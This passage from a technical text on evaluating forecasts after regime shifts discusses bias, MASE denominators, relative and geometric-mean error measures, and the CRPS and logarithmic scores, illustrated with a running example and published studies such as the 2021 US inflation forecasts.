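
| Forecast | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 12 | 12-month bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
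| Naive, one month ahead | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.7 |
| Naive, three months ahead | +20 | +20 | +20 | 0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| Three-month average, one month ahead | +20 | +13.3 | +6.7 | 0 | 0 | +3.3 |
| Average of all data, one month ahead | +20 | +19.7 | +19.4 | +19.0 | +16.9 | +18.4 |

The average of all data still has half of its original bias five years after the shift. The twelve-month figures can also mislead someone choosing a method for the second year. The three-month average has a bias of +3.3 over the first year, close to the +4 of Partly adjusted, but its bias is gone by the fourth month, while that of Partly adjusted never goes away.

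Evaluators should therefore plot the bias by month since the shift, with a separate line for each horizon. The horizon matters because a three-month-ahead forecast cannot use post-shift data until the fourth month, however quickly the method adapts. The plot can also reveal a brief failure. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* points out that instability can cause forecast failure even if it lasts for only a short part of the scored period. With a single series, each point is one noisy error, so averaging over three months or over several series that the same shift affected may help.

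The failure to forecast US inflation in 2021 is an example of persistent bias. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) compares forecasts for the twelve months of that year, when consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93%. The models used data up to December 2020. An ARMA model fitted to data from 1960 onwards forecast 3.52%, and five machine-learning models with about 128 predictors forecast 3.00% on average. The quarterly forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%, even though the forecasters could revise their views during the year.

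Stevanović attributes the failure mainly to the make-up of the training data. If most observations come from a low-inflation regime, the estimated level is close to that regime's average, just as the average of all data stays close to 100 in the running example. Stevanović re-estimated the ARMA model each month through September 2021, but this helped only slowly, and the forecasts never went much above 5%.

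Four adjustments based on earlier experience came closer. An intercept correction, which later sections use as a benchmark, added to the forecast the errors that the same kind of model had made in 1978–79. A more robust version added the average error over many forecast origins from 1973 to 1980. The similarity method refitted the model to data from 1973–1980 alone, and the kernel method gave more weight to months when oil prices had grown at a similar rate. Stevanović's monthly figures imply the following scores, in percentage points.

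| Forecast for 2021 | Bias | MAE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unadjusted ARMA | −3.41 | 3.52 |
| Intercept correction | −0.10 | 2.77 |
| Robust intercept correction | −1.93 | 2.59 |
| Similarity | −0.74 | 2.07 |
| Kernel | +0.89 | 1.94 |

The intercept correction had the highest MAE of the four adjusted forecasts but almost no bias, because its large misses in both directions cancelled. It copied the month-to-month errors of 1978–79, including noise unrelated to 2021. The robust version averaged out most of that noise, so it had a lower MAE despite a much larger bias.

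Stevanović judges the forecasts by their annual average because the policy question in early 2021 was whether inflation would be high over the whole year. Bias is the right measure for that question, but someone who needed month-by-month forecasts should have preferred the kernel method. The bias of −0.10 is probably partly due to luck. When Stevanović varied the start of the reference episode between September 1977 and April 1979, the forecasts stayed between 6% and 8%, which is good but less exact. The choice of the 1970s may also reflect hindsight, although Stevanović argues that supply-chain pressure and rising oil prices already pointed to that decade in December 2020. He also reports using the analogy to forecast in May 2021.

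A single bias figure can also hide changes over time. The unadjusted ARMA forecast had a bias of −1.0 in the first quarter, −5.0 in the second, −1.2 in the third and −6.4 in the fourth. An evaluation that ended in March would have found only a modest bias. Because all the forecasts had the same origin, the later months also had longer horizons, so these figures can't separate the effect of the horizon from the growth of the shift itself.

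### Corrections that outlast the bias

Subtracting a method's recent average error from its next forecast can correct a bias in one direction. This works well if a level shift lasts, but it creates a new bias if the shift reverses. In the running example, correcting Unchanged by its average error over the first six months would remove the whole bias, give or take about 2 points of noise. If a court struck down the intervention after a year and the series returned to 100, a correction based on the last six errors would make the next forecast 20 points too low, and the new bias would take six months to disappear.

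Seong and Lee found that such corrections did badly on the Bank of Korea's forecasts when the bias changed sign. They tested a correction based on the mean of recent errors and another that predicted each error from the previous one (AR(1)). The table shows the root mean squared error of the corrected forecasts divided by that of the originals, so the correction made the forecasts worse wherever the value is above 1.

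| Quarters ahead | Mean error, 2016–2019 | Mean error, 2020 to mid-2024 | AR(1), 2016–2019 | AR(1), 2020 to mid-2024 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

From 2020 onwards, the mean-error correction made the forecasts 22% to 30% worse at every horizon. The Bank tended to over-forecast inflation in 2019 and 2020 and under-forecast it in 2021 and 2022, so a correction based on the earlier errors pushed later forecasts in the wrong direction. Seong and Lee note that using only the latest error would speed up the response but do worse once the new regime settled, because the Bank rarely repeated an error of the same size. They also suggest that the pandemic made errors less systematic, which would weaken any correction. The evidence is thin because the later period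 has at most nine half-years. The mean-error correction had also already failed at three of the four horizons before 2020.

Forecasting models can overreact in a similar way without any explicit correction. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) tested the time-series foundation models Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT on New Zealand's economic growth from 1999 to 2024. The models forecast one quarter ahead, using all the data up to that point. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues report that the forecasts overshot immediately after a shock subsided and then drifted back, which left a systematic bias in the period after COVID-19. They recommend a light recalibration after such shocks.

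The tables in Jetwiriyanon and colleagues' paper contain only unsigned measures such as MAE, so they do not establish the size or direction of this bias. For goods-producing industries in 2023–24, TimeGPT had an MAE of 3.85 percentage points, compared with 1.71 for repeating the last value and 0.57 for the base version of Moirai. TimeGPT's MAE is consistent with forecasts that recovered slowly from the shock, but errors in both directions could produce the same figure. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the models' pretraining data may have included these series, which could explain Moirai's low error.

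The target series measure growth over the previous year, which may also contribute to the overshoot. A sudden fall in output lowers annual growth at first and then raises it a year later, when the depressed quarter becomes the base for comparison. A model that extrapolates either phase will overshoot, even if output has returned to normal.

### How precisely twelve months measure bias

The bias is an average of twelve errors, so it is uncertain. If the errors are independent with standard deviation *s*, the standard error of the bias is s/√n, or about 1.4 points in the running example. A measured bias of +4 is then 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval of about +1.2 to +6.8. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the forecast was too high on average.

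Real errors are often autocorrelated, meaning that a high error this month makes a high error next month more likely. If the correlation between errors *k* months apart is ρᵏ, the standard error becomes

(s/√n) · √[1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ],

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. With ρ at 0.7, the standard error over twelve months is about 3.0 points. The 95% interval around +4 then runs from about −2 to +10, so the bias may not be distinguishable from zero. Twelve months of such errors contain about as much information on the bias as three independent ones. For a bias of 4 points to equal two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 33 months of data instead of 7. A bias of +20 would still be obvious within the first year.

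Autocorrelation also makes the noise in a short run of errors look smaller than it is, so ignoring it understates the standard error further. In this case, an analyst who estimated *s* from the twelve errors and used the simple formula would typically get a standard error of about 1.2 instead of 3.0. Chagas and colleagues handle the problem with a block bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the errors in blocks of ten consecutive days and so preserves most of the dependence between neighbouring errors. A block bootstrap needs many blocks, and twelve monthly errors provide very few. Reporting the standard error under several plausible values of ρ, perhaps taken from the forecasting method's errors before the shift, is more practical.

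Even so, a partly missed level shift can show up in bias sooner than in MAE. If the errors are independent, the 4-point bias of Partly adjusted is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Its MAE is 1.2 points higher than Ideal's, but the standard error of that difference over twelve months is about 1.0, so Partly adjusted would have the lower MAE by chance in roughly one year out of ten.

In the inflation comparison, the simple formula gives standard errors of 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. The unadjusted ARMA forecast was clearly too low, with a bias of −3.41. The biases of the intercept correction, the similarity method and the kernel method were all within about 1.3 standard errors of zero, so twelve months of data are too few to tell which of the three came closest to the right level.

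## Scaled errors: what MASE divides by after a shift

An MAE is hard to judge without knowing the scale of the series. *Error measures*, a chapter of a demand forecasting textbook, gives the example of an MAE of 15, which is excellent for a product that sells about 2,000 units a month and poor for one that sells 30. MASE removes the units by dividing the MAE by the average error that a naive forecast made on the training data. For training values y₁ to y_T, the non-seasonal denominator is

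Q = [1/(T − 1)] Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|,

where the sum runs from t = 2 to T. For seasonal data with *m* periods in a year, it is

Q = [1/(T − m)] Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ|,

where the sum runs from t = m + 1 to T. In both cases MASE = MAE / Q.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because the measures then in use could be infinite or undefined on ordinary data. Percentage errors divide each error by the outcome, so they fail when the outcome is zero. Relative errors divide each error by the naive forecast's error for the same month, so they fail when two consecutive values are equal. They applied four simple forecasting methods to three series: one from the M3 forecasting competition, monthly returns on Disney stock, and sales of a lubricant. Of the scale-free measures they calculated, only MASE could be used for these series. Its denominator is an average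 over the whole training period, so the non-seasonal version is zero only if every training value is the same.

Percentage errors also favour forecasts that are too low. *Error measures* illustrates this with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Forecasting 3.5 gives an average percentage error of 71%, but forecasting 2 gives 52%. After a level shift, percentage errors therefore make a missed fall look worse than an equally large missed rise. A forecast of 100 is 25% too high if the outcome is 80, while a forecast of 80 is only 20% too low if the outcome is 100. MASE scores the two misses equally. But MASE is a multiple of MAE, so forecasting the median still minimises it on average, and for products that sell nothing in most months the best forecast by MASE is zero.

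### What a MASE of 1 means

In its standard definition, MASE divides the model's error by the naive forecast's error on the training data, one step or one season ahead. Software documentation often describes a value below 1 as a win over the naive forecast. mlr-org's *mlr measures fcst.mase* does so beside a formula that takes the naive error from the training series, and SAP's *Expected MASE* likewise says that a value above 1 means the model did worse than the naive forecast. Both readings are right only if the naive error comes from the scored period. Hyndman and Koehler more carefully interpreted a value of 2 in their own results to mean that the errors on new data were about twice as large as the naive forecast's one-step errors on the training data.

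A forecast can have a MASE well above 1 and still beat the naive forecast. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, compares simple forecasts of the Dow Jones Index over 42 days. The drift method, which extends the average past change, has a MASE of 2.79, compared with 3.32 for the naive forecast.

A forecast can also have a MASE below 1 and still be less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast over the test period. In the same section, the seasonal naive forecast of Australian beer production has a MASE of 0.94 in the test period, so a forecast with a MASE of 0.97 would have been less accurate.

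The horizon explains many of the high values. If a series is a random walk, in which each monthly change is independent noise with mean zero, no method can beat the naive forecast, but the naive forecast's typical error still grows with the square root of the horizon. Averaged over horizons of one to twelve months from a fixed origin, its expected MAE is about 2.4 times its one-step MAE, so the best possible forecast has a MASE of about 2.4. *Error measures* cites a comparison of competitive methods that found a MASE of 1.38 for monthly data, 1.43 for quarterly and 2.28 for yearly.

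Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this also makes MASE values incomparable between datasets with different horizons. An evaluator can use multi-step naive errors in the denominator as well, but they warn that this complicates the calculation and may make the result harder to interpret.

After a regime shift, whether a method's MASE is above or below 1 may not show whether it beat the naive forecast, even at a horizon of one month. In the running example, the rolling naive forecast has an expected MAE of 6.84 over the first year. Dividing that by its pre-shift error of 5.64 gives a MASE of 1.21, so a method with a MASE of 1.1 would have beaten it.

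Suppose the intervention also halved the noise, to a standard deviation of 2.5. Once the series has settled, the naive forecast has an expected MAE of 2.82 and a MASE of 0.50. A forecast with an MAE of 4 would have a MASE of 0.71, which looks good, but its average error would be 42% larger than that of the naive forecast.

### How the shift enters the denominator

If the forecast origin is the last month before the intervention, the denominator uses only data from the old regime. The difference between two independent months has a standard deviation of 5√2, or 7.07, and a mean absolute value of 5.642. The denominator changes when the origin is late enough for the training data to include the shift.

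Suppose an evaluator scores forecasts for the second year after the intervention and has 60 months of training data, of which the last 12 follow the shift. A difference that crosses the shift has an average absolute size of 20.01. The one-step denominator contains 59 differences, and only one of them crosses the shift, so its expected value is

(58 × 5.642 + 20.01) / 59 = 5.89.

The seasonal denominator compares each month with the same month a year earlier. It contains 48 differences, and 12 of them cross the shift:

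(36 × 5.642 + 12 × 20.01) / 48 = 9.23.

The running example has no seasonality, but an evaluator who applied one rule to all monthly series would still use this second denominator. The table shows how the choice of denominator affects the MASE of Partly adjusted, the forecast of 84 each month, whose expected MAE is 5.20 throughout.

| Training data and denominator | Value of denominator | MASE of Partly adjusted |
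|---|---:|---:|
| 60 months before the shift, either denominator | 5.64 | 0.92 |
| Last 12 months after the shift, one-step | 5.89 | 0.88 |
| Last 12 months after the shift, 12-month seasonal | 9.23 | 0.56 |

The one-step denominator rises by about 4%, which is negligible for most purposes, but the seasonal denominator rises by about 64%. An evaluator who used the seasonal denominator in both years would report that the MASE had fallen by 39%, although the forecast was no closer to the outcomes.

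The effect also lasts a long time if the training window keeps all the old data. After another five years, 12 of the 108 seasonal differences would still cross the shift, and the denominator would be 28% above its old value. A temporary disturbance can have the same effect. If a series fell for six months and then recovered, the seasonal differences would compare the six disturbed months with normal months a year earlier, and six normal months a year later with the disturbed ones.

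### One series, one denominator

None of this can change which forecast wins on a single series, provided that every error has the same denominator. For forecasts A and B,

MASE_A − MASE_B = (MAE_A − MAE_B) / Q.

Since Q is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so on a single series the forecast with the lower MAE also has the lower MASE. The ratios match too, so if A's MAE is 30% higher than B's, A's MASE is 30% higher than B's.

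The condition can fail in a rolling evaluation if the software recalculates the denominator at each origin. The score is then the average of |eₜ|/Qₜ, and months with a larger denominator count for less. In the running example, starting with 48 months of pre-shift data, the seasonal denominator rises from 5.64 for the first post-shift month to 9.23 for the thirteenth. The early months, when the three-month average does badly, therefore count most. Over the first 14 months, the three-month average has a lower expected MAE than the naive forecast, 6.53 against 6.67. But if each month's error is divided by the expected denominator at its origin, the naive forecast has the lower score, 0.93 against 0.94. The differences are small, but the ranking reverses only because the denominator changes.

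A fixed denominator is also convenient for statistical testing. The Diebold–Mariano test checks whether two forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain. It averages the differences between their losses in each period and divides that average by its standard error. If the forecasts are equally accurate, the result should follow a standard normal distribution when there is enough data. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argues that this holds for scaled errors because every error is divided by the same number, so they behave statistically like ordinary absolute errors. Percentage and relative errors have denominators that can come close to zero in individual periods, so their variance may be infinite and the normal approximation can fail.

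Franses checked this by simulation. The outcome depended equally on two independent variables, and each of two models used only one of them, so neither had an advantage. Franses fitted the models to 1,000 observations, made 1,000 one-step forecasts with each, and repeated this 10,000 times. The test statistic followed a standard normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors. For percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to a naive forecast, its distribution was far from standard normal.

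This is a good reason to prefer MASE to percentage errors, but not to MAE. On a single series, MASE divides every error by the same number, which cancels out of the test statistic, so MASE and MAE give exactly the same test result. The simulation had 1,000 forecasts and no regime shift, and twelve post-shift months may be too few for the normal approximation to hold with any of these measures.

### Averages across series

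With more than one series, the denominator affects the ranking because it determines the weight of each series. Suppose forecasters A and B each forecast two series. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the steady series and 10 in the volatile one, which gives naive errors of 1.13 and 11.28.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---:|---:|
| MAE, steady series | 4 | 6 |
| MAE, volatile series | 12 | 6 |
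| Mean MAE | 8 | 6 |
| MASE, steady series | 3.54 | 5.32 |
| MASE, volatile series | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Mean MASE | 2.30 | 2.92 |

B has the lower mean MAE, but A has the lower mean MASE. Dividing by the naive error makes each unit of error in the steady series count ten times as much as a unit in the volatile one, so A's advantage of 2 units in the steady series outweighs its disadvantage of 6 units in the volatile one. Mean MAE is the better guide if both series count patients at hospitals where an empty bed costs the same. If one series is in tonnes and the other in dollars, mean MAE is meaningless and the errors need some scaling. However, MASE gives more weight to series that were easy to forecast in the past, and these are not necessarily more important.

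After a shift, the weights can be lowest for the series that shifted, which is unhelpful when the average is meant to show how well a method copes with the shift. Suppose two series both resemble the running example, but the intervention reached only one of them, a year before the forecast origin. With the seasonal denominator, an error in the affected series counts 39% less than the same error in the unaffected one. Chance also affects the weights, since even with 60 months of unshifted data, the one-step denominator in the running example has a standard error of about 12%.

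Davydenko and Fildes (2013) prove in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that MASE over many series is a weighted arithmetic mean of the ratios of a method's MAE to the naive MAE on each series, with weights equal to the numbers of forecasts. This mean tends to favour the benchmark. If a method halves the naive error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2 and their mean is 1.25, so the method appears worse overall even though it gained and lost by the same factor. The mean is also sensitive to very small denominators, which are most likely in short series.

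### Freezing the denominator

The simplest way to keep the shift out of the scale is to calculate the denominator from pre-shift data alone and use it at every later origin. In the running example, the denominator then stays at 5.64, and Partly adjusted has a MASE of 0.92 in every year. The SynForecast experiment, described in a later section, likewise measures errors on the scale of the unshifted series.

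Freezing the denominator requires a date for the shift, and estimating that date from the outcomes brings back the selection problem. The old scale may also have little relevance to the new regime. In the Texas measles data, weekly counts fell so far after the vaccine that a pre-1963 denominator would probably give even mediocre forecasts a MASE well below 1. A frozen MASE still ranks forecasts of one series correctly and makes their scores comparable from year to year, but it can't show whether the forecasts are good by the standards of the new regime.

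### Relative MAE over the scored period

Relative MAE divides a forecast's MAE by a benchmark's MAE over the same months, so a value below 1 means that the forecast beat the benchmark. Here the benchmark is the naive forecast from the same pre-shift origin.

| Forecast | MAE | MASE, frozen denominator | Relative MAE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 3.99 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Partly adjusted | 5.20 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
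| Unchanged | 20.0 | 3.5 | 1.00 |

Relative MAE shows that Unchanged did no better than repeating the last value, which its MASE of 3.5 does not show. But both adjusted forecasts look excellent because the benchmark missed the shift completely. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that large benchmark errors make a method's own errors look smaller in relative measures. Taking the arithmetic mean of relative MAEs across series would also repeat the weighting problem, because the series with the largest shifts would have the largest denominators.

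With a fixed origin, the denominator also depends heavily on one observation. If the value in the last month before the intervention were 92, the naive forecast would miss by about 12 and the relative MAE of Partly adjusted would be 0.43, compared with 0.19 if that value were 108. Hyndman and Koehler add that relative measures need several forecasts of the same series. A fixed origin provides only one at each horizon, so the ratio at a single horizon compares two errors and is very unstable.

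Some software scales by the naive error of the scored period by default. In version 0.0.8 of yardstick, an R package, the function calculates the naive error from the test data unless the user supplies one from the training data, according to the documentation reproduced in Quantargo's *mase*. *Error measures* describes this scaling as defensible but notes that it is not MASE as the literature defines it. According to tidymodels, the project behind the package, the original definition uses training data because the test-data error may be impossible to calculate when the horizon is very short. With a seasonal lag of 12 months, even a full year of monthly test data is too short, since no month in it has a counterpart a year earlier.

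This default is not quite a relative MAE either, because the first test month has no earlier value in the test data and the calculation leaves out the naive forecast's error for that month. In the running example, the shift happens in that month, so the denominator is 5.64 instead of 6.84, the rolling naive forecast's average error over the year. If the shift halved the noise, the forecast with an MAE of 4 would score 0.71 with training data in the denominator and 1.42 with settled test data. A published MASE is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which data the denominator used.

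### Geometric means of ratios

Davydenko and Fildes recommend averaging relative MAEs with a geometric mean, which treats halving and doubling as equal and opposite. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, set out the procedure. For each series *i*, the evaluator divides the method's MAE on the test data by the benchmark's MAE at the same horizon to get a ratio rᵢ. The average relative MAE is

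AvgRelMAE = exp[ Σ nᵢ ln rᵢ / Σ nᵢ ],

where nᵢ is the number of forecasts scored for series *i*. They suggest leaving out the most extreme 5% of the weighted logarithms at each end if their distribution is far from normal. A signed-rank test can then check whether the typical logarithm differs from zero.

The geometric mean also makes the ranking independent of the denominators, because dividing A's geometric mean by B's cancels each series' denominator. In the earlier example, the ratios of A's MAE to B's are 4/6 and 12/6, and their geometric mean is 1.15. A's errors are therefore about 15% larger by this measure, whether the evaluator scales them by naive errors from before the shift, after it or not at all. Mean MAE gives the same ranking here, but the two can differ.

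Davydenko and Fildes tested several measures on monthly sales forecasts for 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Experts had adjusted 4,779 of the software's 6,882 forecasts. When the experts raised a forecast, MASE stayed at 0.97, while the geometric mean showed a 4% improvement. For all adjustments together, both measures improved, MASE by about 6% (from 0.96 to 0.90) and the geometric mean by 10%. The data do not specifically test forecasts after a regime shift.

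The geometric mean also has drawbacks. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a near-perfect result on one series can outweigh poor results on all the others. For example, a method whose errors are 50% larger than the benchmark's on ten series and 99% smaller on an eleventh has a geometric mean of 0.95, so it appears better than the benchmark. An MAE of zero on any series makes the logarithm undefined. Davydenko and Fildes add that the measure can be biased when there are only a few errors per series, although they found the bias usually negligible with more than five. By that standard, twelve post-shift months are enough, but a single forecast per series at each horizon is too few.

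The geometric mean also does not weight series by volume. Cutting an error from 2 beds to 1 counts as much as cutting one from 200 beds to 100, so a hospital group planning its total capacity would still do better with mean MAE.

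## CRPS: scoring the whole forecast distribution

MAE, bias and MASE use only the point forecast, so they cannot distinguish Ideal from Adjusted but wide. The CRPS can, because it scores the whole forecast distribution.

### Three formulas for the same score

The first formula is that of the threshold-weighted CRPS described earlier, without the weight:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

F(z) is again the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is the distribution function of a forecast that puts all its probability on the outcome y, so the CRPS integrates the squared gap between the two functions over z.

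Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a second formula, here with the sign set so that lower is better:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second is a credit for spread, which partly offsets the extra distance that a wide forecast incurs.

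The third formula uses the quantile loss. If q is the forecast's quantile at level α, its loss is

(1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y).

For a 90% quantile forecast q, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above q and 0.1 per unit when it is below. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) shows that the CRPS is twice the average of this quantile loss over all levels between 0 and 1. Some papers leave out the factor of two, which halves the score.

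All three formulas give the same CRPS in a small example. Suppose a forecast gives 80 and 100 a 50% chance each, and the outcome is 80. Between 80 and 100, F is 0.5 and the outcome's step function is 1, so the integral is 0.5² × 20 = 5. Draws from the forecast are on average 10 from the outcome and 10 from each other, so the second formula gives 10 − 10/2 = 5. In the third formula, the quantiles up to the 50% level equal 80 and have zero loss, while the higher ones equal 100 and have a loss of 20(1 − α) each. The average loss over all levels is 2.5, and doubling it gives 5.

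If the forecaster issues a single number x, both draws equal x and the credit for spread is zero, so the CRPS is just the absolute error |x − y|. Gneiting and Raftery note that point forecasts can therefore be compared directly with forecast distributions. However, this comparison treats a point forecast as a claim of certainty. In the running example, a point forecast of 80 has an expected CRPS of 3.99, the same as its MAE, compared with 2.82 for Ideal.

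### Why honest reporting scores best

Suppose the outcome really has distribution G. The expected CRPS of forecast F is then

½ E|Y − Y′| + ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz,

where Y and Y′ are independent draws from G. The forecaster cannot change the first part, which reflects the noise in the series. The second part is zero only if F and G are the same, so any other forecast has a worse expected score. This makes the CRPS strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

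In the court challenge described earlier, for example, the intervention has a 30% chance of going ahead. The forecaster issues a mixture that gives the new regime probability p and the old regime 1 − p. The expected CRPS is 2.82 + 14.37(1 − p)² if the intervention goes ahead and 2.82 + 14.37p² if it does not. Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives an expected score of 5.84 when p matches the actual probability of 0.3, compared with 7.13 for ignoring the intervention (p = 0) and 12.9 for treating it as certain (p = 1).

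Some plausible alternatives lack this property. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion that adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. A forecaster can always improve this score by claiming zero variance, even though the criterion seems to reward both accuracy and precision. The CRPS gives credit for spread, which removes the incentive to claim zero variance.

### Expected scores in the running example

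For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS is

σ [u(2Φ(u) − 1) + 2φ(u) − 1/√π], with u = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. If the outcomes are also normal, with standard deviation *s*, and the forecast has a bias of *b*, the expected score is

τ√(2/π) · exp(−b²/2τ²) + b[1 − 2Φ(−b/τ)] − σ/√π, with τ² = σ² + s².

The first two terms are the earlier formula for the expected MAE, with τ replacing *s* because the distance between a draw and the outcome depends on the spread of both. The last term is the credit for spread.

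| Forecast | Average distance | Credit for spread | Expected CRPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal | 5.64 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Partly adjusted | 6.52 | 2.82 | 3.70 |
| Adjusted but wide | 12.62 | 8.46 | 4.15 |
| Unchanged but wide | 23.12 | 10.66 | 12.45 |
| Unchanged | 20.01 | 2.82 | 17.19 |

The "adjusted but wide" forecast scores slightly worse than a point forecast of 80. If both are centred correctly, a normal forecast whose standard deviation is 2.8 times too large has the same expected CRPS as a forecast with no spread, so the score alone cannot show whether a forecast was too cautious or too confident. Taillardat and colleagues found that, for heavy-tailed distributions, a forecast that exaggerates the extremes can likewise score the same as one that understates them.

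### The best spread for a given bias

Extra spread helps a forecast with the wrong centre, and the normal formula shows by how much. Suppose the noise is negligible and the forecast misses by *b*. The score is then

b[2Φ(b/σ) − 1] + 2σφ(b/σ) − σ/√π.

Its derivative with respect to σ simplifies to 2φ(b/σ) − 1/√π. Setting this to zero gives exp(−b²/2σ²) = 1/√2, so

σ = b/√(ln 2) ≈ 1.2b.

At that spread the score is about 0.59*b*, compared with *b* for a point forecast. A forecaster who misses the shift can therefore avoid at most about 40% of the penalty by widening a normal forecast distribution.

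Noise changes these figures only slightly in the running example. For a forecast centred on 100, the best standard deviation is 24.3, which gives a CRPS of 12.2. The Unchanged but wide forecast has a standard deviation of 18.9 and scores 12.5. This is 28% lower than the score of Unchanged, a fair improvement for allowing that the old level might not last. But it is still three times the score of Adjusted but wide and more than four times that of Ideal, so the extra spread does not make it a good forecast. A standard deviation of 80 would give a score of 20.8, worse than Unchanged.

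Spread affects the CRPS much less when the bias is small. For the Partly adjusted forecast, raising the standard deviation from 5 to its best value, about 6.6, would lower the CRPS only from 3.70 to 3.64.

The factor of 1.2 applies to a single miss whose size is already known, so it is not a rule for setting the spread in advance. If a forecaster's misses over many shifts followed a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 20, the best spread would be 20, because the CRPS is proper.

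A study of wind speed forecasts shows how CRPS rewards better spread. In *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting in Hungary*, Baran, Nemoda and Horányi (2012) corrected an ensemble of 11 model runs for ten cities. The original 90% intervals covered only 55% of outcomes. The correction roughly doubled their width and raised coverage to 90%. The MAE of the median fell by 5%, from 1.12 to 1.07 metres per second, but the CRPS fell by 12%, from 0.860 to 0.758.

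### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density, so it depends only on how much density the forecast gave to the value that occurred. It is also strictly proper. For a normal forecast it equals, apart from a constant,

ln σ + (y − μ)²/2σ².

As Gneiting notes, the CRPS grows linearly with the size of a large miss, while the logarithmic score grows with its square. If a forecast with a standard deviation of 5 misses by 40 instead of 20, its CRPS roughly doubles, from 17.2 to 37.2, but the squared term in the logarithmic score quadruples, from 8 to 32.

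The table shows how much worse each forecast scores than Ideal. The columns have different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Forecast | Excess CRPS | Excess logarithmic score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Partly adjusted | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Adjusted but wide | 1.33 | 0.65 |
| Unchanged but wide | 9.63 | 1.42 |
| Unchanged | 14.37 | 8.00 |

CRPS and the logarithmic score rank the forecasts in the same order, but the logarithmic score penalizes confidence much more heavily. The excess CRPS of "Unchanged" is 1.5 times that of "Unchanged but wide", while its excess logarithmic score is 5.6 times as large. An excess logarithmic score of 8 means that "Ideal" typically gave the outcome about 3,000 times as much density as the forecast being scored.

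The logarithmic score also gives much more credit for assigning a small probability to a shift that then happens. In the earlier example, the forecaster gives a sudden fall to 80 a 2% chance. If the fall happens, having included that chance reduces the excess CRPS only from 14.4 to 13.8, but it reduces the excess logarithmic score from 8.0 to about 3.5. The logarithmic score therefore better shows which forecasters considered an unforeseen shift possible at all.

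However, the logarithmic score is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero density, so a single month can decide a whole comparison. It also gives no credit for putting probability near the outcome, and it is hard to calculate from forecasts made up of samples or quantiles. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) concludes that how severely a score should penalize misses depends on the application, and that the CRPS may seem lenient in some settings. The CRPS is the more natural choice when losses grow in proportion to the size of the miss, as they roughly do for spare hospital beds. The logarithmic score is a useful check when a confident miss could be catastrophic.

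The choice is unavoidable because, as Waghmare and Ziegel explain, different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An average CRPS does not explain why a forecast did badly. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, split it into three parts:

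CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate them, the evaluator first recalibrates the forecasts, replacing each one with the distribution of outcomes that tended to follow forecasts like it. Miscalibration is the amount by which recalibration improves the score. Uncertainty is the score from using the overall distribution of outcomes as the forecast for every case, and discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts improve on that score. Forecasts discriminate well if they distinguish high outcomes from low ones, even if the stated levels are wrong.

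The five example forecasts have zero discrimination because each is the same in every month. Uncertainty is 2.82, and any CRPS above that is miscalibration, so the decomposition gives no information beyond the excess CRPS already shown. It is more useful for forecasts that vary, such as rolling ones.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* shows why discrimination matters. The paper uses the quantile loss to compare forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on US stock-index futures from 2008 to 2021. A model based on intraday data had the best score, 4.02, although its miscalibration was the highest of the three methods, at 0.27. Taking the quantile from the last 250 trading days gave the worst score, 5.11, but the lowest miscalibration, 0.08. This was the only method to pass the calibration test, so an evaluator who checked only calibration would have chosen it, even though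 it was the slowest to respond to crises.

These results rest on 14 years of daily data, and twelve months are far too few to estimate the parts reliably. In the most literal version of the decomposition, the evaluator recalibrates each forecast using only cases with an identical forecast distribution. If no two forecasts are identical, each recalibrated forecast is its own outcome and scores perfectly, so the entire CRPS is counted as miscalibration.

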